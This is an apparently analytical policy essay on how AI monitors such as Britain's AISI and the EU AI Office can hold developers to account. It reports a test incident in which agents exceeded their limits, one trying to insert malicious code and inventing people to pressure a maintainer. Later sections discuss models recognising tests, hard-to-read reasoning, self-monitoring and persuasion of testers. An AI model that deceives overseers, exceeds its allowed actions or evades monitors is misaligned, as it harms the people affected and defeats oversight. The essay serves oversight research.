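On 28 July 2026, security staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that AI agents had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet since 25 July. The agents' task was to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 actions outside the limits of the test.

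Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures are a poor guide to how often either model would misbehave elsewhere, because one agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts and material that an earlier one had left.

In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it admitted that several attempts came close to succeeding and that vigilant people had stopped them, with no reliable technical barrier as a backup.

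AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear impossible to solve by permitted means. AISI had not specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because earlier experience had not clearly shown that models with safety training needed such an instruction.

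AISI had some reason to be more careful. On 21 July it reported finding cheating in all its evaluations of hacking skill, and OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in the same day. The unauthorised actions began four days later. AISI says it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

After the alert, AISI stopped the tests and isolated the affected machines within an hour. Later that day it cut off all users' access to the models and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. AISI also contacted GitHub, which hosted the software project, and others affected. It had published its own account by 5 August, when Muncaster (2026) reported the incident in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*.

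AISI promised to require a reason for any future internet access, to monitor tests live so it can block forbidden actions, and to check that agents can solve each task in the intended way. It also began searching its past tests for similar behaviour. In October it published an update on its security changes, saying some work remained, and an analysis of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did.

AISI deserves credit for being open about an incident that embarrassed both it and the government. But it took three days to notice the problem, and caught it through general security monitoring because nobody was watching the test itself. AISI also wrote the account of its own failure. It planned an independent review by METR, but the two were still settling what the review would cover, so AISI had a say in the scope of the investigation into itself, as OpenAI did in July.

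Like a hired evaluator, a public monitor can cause the kind of harm it exists to prevent, so someone outside it should be able to inspect its tests. The Commons committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit a model's release, and suspend a service, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. If Parliament applied the power to pause testing to government tests, the regulator could oversee AISI as well as the companies.

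### What the EU's AI Office may demand

The European Commission already has many of the powers that the committee wants for Britain. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test those models, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It enforces them through the AI Office, part of its digital department.

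| Power | Main condition |
|---|---|
| Demand documents and information | The Office needs them to check whether a developer is obeying the Act |
| Examine a model, including its source code | The documents are not enough, or the Office is investigating a systemic risk |
| Require measures to reduce a risk | An examination has raised a serious and substantiated concern |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU | The Commission considers it necessary and appropriate |
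| Fine the developer | It broke the rules, refused information or access, or ignored a required measure |

A fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Larch, the hypothetical developer, had a turnover of €20 billion, it would risk up to €600 million, about eleven days' revenue. It might accept a fine that size to protect an important launch, so the power to take a model off the European market is probably the stronger threat.

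Developers do not need the Office's permission to release a model, so a dangerous one could be on sale before the Office has examined it. The Act also largely exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market. The Office's powers are therefore least certain over models that a company uses only internally.

The Office has its own technical staff but also relies on outsiders. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical work on risks such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. AISI's annual budget is several times larger. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to examine a model, and a scientific panel of up to 60 specialists can formally alert the Office to a dangerous one. Panel members must be independent of AI developers, which narrows the choice of experts.

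For most of its existence, the Office has had to rely on persuasion. Its main tool was a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, that explains how developers can meet their duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act, but they have to show their compliance another way.

By December 2026 the Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act were four months old. The Commission had opened a case against X in December 2023 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and took two years to fine it. At that pace, a fine under the AI Act would not come before the middle of 2028. The AI Office could demand information much sooner, but confidentiality rules might keep the public from learning what it received.

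### The uses Europe leaves out

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so the Commission had little room to claim authority over it.

The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption. If an intelligence service's system is also used for ordinary policing, the Act covers the policing use. The Office also still oversees a general-purpose model on public sale when a defence ministry buys it, but it oversees only the model itself and could not investigate how the ministry had adapted it or what went wrong in use. If Larch sold the same model to a hospital and an air force, the Office could ask Larch about a serious failure at the hospital, but a similar failure in a military targeting system would be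 outside its oversight.

National courts and parliaments may oversee these uses, but their powers differ across 27 countries. The arrangement looks like a reserved domain, except that elected governments agreed to it openly and no army forced them to. A government might be tempted to label an embarrassing project as national security. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that governments can't escape EU law just by invoking national security, but people can't challenge the label if they don't know the project exists.

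AISI has no such exclusion in law because it has no legal powers over anyone's use of AI. Its ties to GCHQ may help it learn about some secret uses but give it no authority to stop them.

### How well each could hold custody

If Larch refused to hand over a model a week before launch, AISI could complain to ministers or, if they allowed it, to the public. The AI Office could demand access and have Larch fined for refusing, but the launch would probably go ahead first. Neither body is well equipped for a dispute that lasts only a week, although the Office could still force an examination afterwards.

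AISI has a better record than the Office of reporting unwelcome findings, but the Office is better able to get them acted on. The Office must be able to defend its evidence, because a developer can challenge the Commission's decisions in court. An uncertain test result that would persuade a cooperative company to fix a problem might not justify ordering an unwilling company to withdraw its product. The Office therefore needs testers at least as good as AISI's.

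AISI has also been through a change of prime minister and a crisis it caused. It kept publishing, got a new director and received more money. That is encouraging, but Burnham moved it without asking Parliament, and a less friendly successor could weaken it the same way. The European Parliament and the member governments would have to agree to repeal the Commission's powers. The Office is less secure, because the Commission created it by its own decision and could give it fewer staff or a more compliant head without changing the Act.

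In three years, AISI has shown that a civilian office can recruit good testers and publish findings about powerful companies while those companies find it useful to cooperate. It is still unclear what would happen if cooperation went against the companies' interests. The EU's powers may eventually provide evidence on that, but comparing the two directly could mislead. Developers might show AISI more than they show the EU's AI Office because the Office can punish them, or because they value AISI's testing more.

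Anthropic's handling of Mythos comes close to a direct comparison between AISI and the AI Office. Anthropic gave the model to AISI and, according to The Star, to no other government body outside the United States, which would mean the AI Office did not receive it. But this was in spring 2026, before the Commission could demand access. A fairer test would be the next model that a developer shares with AISI and tries to withhold from the AI Office.

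## What AI companies and their systems keep after a monitor is in place

A developer that opens its models to Britain's AISI, or obeys the EU's AI Act, still owns the models. It can outbid a government for staff, give money to politicians and sell to the ministries that employ the monitor. Its AI systems keep whatever skill they have at recognising a test or persuading a tester. All of these powers could weaken a monitor's custody, but the company or its systems may never have used them against a monitor.

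### Control of the models

A developer can take away access more easily than any other part of custody. A frontier model normally runs on computers that the developer owns or rents, and testers reach it through an account that the developer can close. To run the model on its own computers, a monitor would need a copy of the weights and a lot of computing power. Even METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack relied on free computing credits.

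AI developers have far more money than the bodies that monitor them. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Congress would need more than 8,000 years to give CAISI that much at $10 million a year. There is no public evidence that a developer has closed a monitor's account to prevent a finding, though METR complained that it had too little time with OpenAI's o3.

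The Pentagon has solved part of this problem for itself as a customer. Since March 2025 it has used Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national-security users. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), once Anthropic delivers a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot change the model, shut it down or see what anyone asks it. The department and its cloud providers run their own tests before approving each new model.

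A law could give a civilian monitor a copy of each frontier model on similar terms. The monitor would keep its copies if the developer stopped cooperating, although it would have to store them very securely. The developer could still withhold its next model. A copy would also reveal little about how the developer trained the model or uses it internally.

### Better-paid jobs

Companies can also hire the monitor's staff. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's share-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee. AISI's job advertisements that year offered researchers up to £145,000.

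Movement of staff between AI companies and monitors can help a monitor. Jade Leung took her knowledge of OpenAI to AISI, and Paul Christiano took his to CAISI. But a tester may go easy on a company where she hopes to work.

Research on other agencies suggests that the prospect of a private job can make officials either more lenient or more aggressive. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, especially in years when those firms were recruiting. The examiners were also lenient towards other firms that might have hired them. But in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) found that the prospect of a private job seemed, on average, to make lawyers at the American financial regulator more aggressive, perhaps because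 winning cases advertised their skill. An AI tester could advertise her skill by finding dangerous flaws, so job prospects might have either effect on her, but no published study has measured this.

Owning shares creates a more direct conflict of interest. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they closed at $97.17 on the first day, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A tester who had kept 10,000 shares from an old job at Anthropic would have gained about $142,000 that day. The shares lost two-thirds of that gain by early trading the next morning. A tester with that much at stake should not write a report that could move the price.

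A monitor can deal with conflicts of interest from share ownership simply by barring its staff from holding shares in AI companies. Staff may also favour a company they hope to work for. The best-tested protection against this is repeat measurement, which was one of several measures tried together in the Gujarat trial. It makes such favours easier to detect and still lets the monitor recruit people with industry experience.

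### Money in elections

A civilian monitor's authority usually comes from legislators, and AI companies and their executives now spend heavily on who those legislators are. Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections, fought over AI policy in the 2026 midterms. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives their totals:

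| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Backers | Investor Marc Andreessen, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and others | Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei and others |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Winning candidates | 41 of 48, with two races then uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The win rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analysed the AI groups' direct spending shortly before the vote and found that only 5% had gone to contested general-election races, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

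The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost in June, but his defeat reduced support for Leading the Future. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million.

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in November. Leading the Future had put more than $4.1 million into Darline Graham's losing Senate campaign in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* gives a higher total because it includes an allied committee. The network also spent over $2 million supporting a winning candidate for governor of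 Florida, Byron Donalds, who then came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose.

Donors may get meetings even with politicians who disagree with them. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. The group randomly described the attendees as either donors or local constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they expected donors. A company could use such a meeting to ask for an exemption or a delay. The Senate's 60-vote threshold also makes it easier for a company to block a monitoring law than to pass one.

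The two networks account for only part of the money. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports $116 million from Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz, and $50 million from Brockman and his wife, mostly for Republicans. Some of that went through Leading the Future. NDTV Profit puts Elon Musk's spending at more than $445 million, though he has many interests besides his AI company. Formal lobbying costs much less. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on it in 2024.

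Public First also gets some of its money from an overseen company, Anthropic. Anthropic has asked for stricter rules than its rivals want, but it has drafted a bill for its own oversight and would naturally prefer legislators who like that draft. So far there is evidence of attempts to influence who writes the rules, but no evidence that either network has changed a monitor's finding.

Disclosure is the usual remedy, and it let journalists and voters see much of this spending before the election. But Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog group says this broke the disclosure rules. Public opinion was probably a stronger check in 2026, when two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do more harm than good, but opinion could change by the next election. A budget fixed for several years would protect a monitor for longer.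 UNMOVIC, the UN weapons inspectorate, had a similar arrangement because it received a share of Iraq's oil revenue, but one case is weak evidence.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to supply AI to the Pentagon. The terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive hacking, but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits, and it could not check whether the military kept to them because it could not see how the military used Claude.

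That autumn the Pentagon demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that the people who wrote existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans.

On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

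Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He formalized the designation on 3 March under two laws. The next day his under secretary Emil Michael, who had just written a memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to a deal.

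Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. A federal judge in California, Rita Lin, suspended one of them on 26 March. On 8 April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other. It gave more weight to the military's needs during the Iran war than to what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The final rulings also went opposite ways:

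| | California court, 27 August | Washington appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Does the law require a hostile supplier? | Yes | No |
| Why did Hegseth act? | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because contract talks had failed |
| Lack of a hearing beforehand | Unconstitutional | Harmless, given the urgency |
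| Result | Designation overturned | Designation upheld, two votes to one |

The courts could disagree about the designations because the two laws define a supply-chain risk differently. Their disagreement over Hegseth's motive is harder to explain because both judged the same events. Lin relied on the government's changing explanations. The government first claimed that Anthropic might switch off Claude during an operation, then conceded that Anthropic could not access the model once the military had it. The appeals court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could supply a new version with unwelcome limits. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the dissenting judge thought the second law also required malicious intent.

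The Pentagon has a reasonable argument that commanders need to know in advance what a system will do. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects to the uncertainty when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses. But the Pentagon could have removed that uncertainty by buying from another supplier, which Lin's ruling expressly allows. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, warns that the appeals court's reasoning could reach much further, such as to a logistics company that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection.

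Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted in Lawfare that the court would probably grant it (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Michael told CNBC the same day that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. The designation that the appeals court upheld remained in force.

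### Dependence in both directions

While the Pentagon was excluding Anthropic, other parts of the government were adopting its newest model, Mythos. According to news reports that Lin cited, the NSA began deploying it in April, although the Pentagon, which oversees the agency, had just declared Anthropic a security risk. Parts of the NSA lost access to the model in June.

This kind of dependence threatens a monitor's authority to act. If the NSA relies on Mythos to find flaws in its own networks, it has a reason to resist any order to stop using Mythos, no matter who discovers the problem behind the order. The Pentagon's experience is a fair test of how hard it is to give up a model. It allowed 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and it used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC. By November, Michael said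 the Pentagon was no longer using Claude for "war activities".

Having several suppliers is therefore a partial countermeasure, and some evidence supports this. Hegseth could threaten Anthropic because, as he told its executives, he had many other vendors. But a second supplier helps less if a monitor finds a fault that all the leading models share.

A company has leverage because it can withhold a model, or its consent to a particular use. The state can respond by cancelling contracts and frightening away other customers. By Anthropic's own estimate, the Pentagon's measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and reduce its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. Eight months after the designation, however, investors bought $81.3 billion of its shares. The state can also get a model taken offline altogether, as the Commerce Department's export-control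 order showed in June.

The state's power to punish developers can also damage monitoring. One piece of evidence against Anthropic was that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. A developer that reads the appeals court's ruling might conclude that it is better off if the government knows less about its faults. That would threaten the monitor's records, because the developer is usually the first to know about those faults.

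Aviation offers a tested remedy. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report safety problems in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them. The aviation regulator generally does not use these reports to punish people, with exceptions such as accidents and crimes. A civilian AI monitor could similarly keep developers' reports of faults from the departments that buy their models. The monitor would still need to act on serious dangers, and companies may be harder than pilots to convince that their reports won't be used against them.

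Some people in the industry also hold roles at the Pentagon. Musk, whose AI company competes with Anthropic, co-leads Project Meridian, a panel on military technology that works under Michael. Three watchdog groups have sued, alleging that the panel breaks the law requiring federal advisory committees to be open and balanced. On 23 November a judge called the panel's work "entirely opaque and closed to the public" and ordered the Pentagon to preserve its records, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'*. No public evidence shows that Musk has used the panel against a competitor or a monitor.

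Congress may find it harder to learn about such arrangements. According to Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says*, Trump has directed federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks about their government work, and to cooperate with the White House on the response. Many AI developers are federal contractors. A subpoena would be the obvious way for Congress to get around this, but the new Congress has not yet had a chance to try one.

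### Systems that recognise a test

A company could cooperate fully and still supply a system that behaves differently during tests, which would make the results less reliable. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to judge which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets came from tests and which came from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that if it compared a random test with a random example of real use, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. A human comparison group scored 0.92. The models tested are now more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

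Apollo Research and OpenAI found that a model can behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and these fell from 13% of trials to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use. The experiment does not show that o3 was trying to mislead its testers.

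A monitor with access to a model's internal workings can partly correct for the model behaving differently when it recognises a test. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers suppressed internal patterns linked to recognising a test, and misbehaviour rose somewhat in some of the tests. An outside monitor with only an ordinary account could not repeat the experiment, but it could compare test results with records of real use if the developer shared them.

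### Reasoning that is harder to read

A model's written reasoning is among the most useful records a monitor can have. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to watch a more capable model for cheating on programming tasks. GPT-4o caught about 95% of the main kinds of cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning, and about 60% when it saw only the actions.

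OpenAI has since found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. The 2025 experiment gives a rough idea of what a monitor could lose, though it used different models and tasks. Baker and colleagues also found that training a model to have innocent-looking reasoning can make it stop mentioning misconduct that it still commits. They recommend that developers avoid such training, at least for now. This protects reasoning that is still readable, but there is no good evidence that it can restore reasoning that has already become hard to read.

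### Monitors built from the company's own models

People cannot read millions of pages of logs, so monitors increasingly use AI to do it. OpenAI's models monitored one another in the 2025 experiment, and METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to investigate an attack that the model had taken part in. There is no evidence that it covered up for other copies of itself, but AI graders tend to favour their own answers, and two copies of a model are likely to miss the same things. The developer can also change or withdraw the model the monitor relies on.

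Using a competitor's model would reduce these problems, but it might send one company's secrets to another. A monitor could avoid that by running an open-weight model on its own computers. The best open-weight models are weaker than the leading closed ones, but that may matter less than it seems. GPT-4o caught most of the cheating by a stronger model when it could read that model's reasoning.

### Systems that can persuade

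The monitor's staff are vulnerable to persuasion by AI systems. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI systems were more persuasive than debating champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Their earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, but the methods that did this also tended to make them less accurate.

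Neither study tested whether an AI system could talk a trained inspector out of a finding. An inspector has logs to check and a professional reason to be suspicious, so she should be harder to persuade than a member of the public. But in AISI's July tests, an AI agent did try, unsuccessfully, to pressure the software maintainer whose job was to check its work.

No counter-measure has direct evidence behind it. A monitor could require a second tester, who has seen the logs but never spoken to the system, to approve any decision to drop a finding. This resembles the repeat measurements in Gujarat, but the auditors there had to resist a factory owner's money, while people testing an AI system may have to resist arguments from the system itself.
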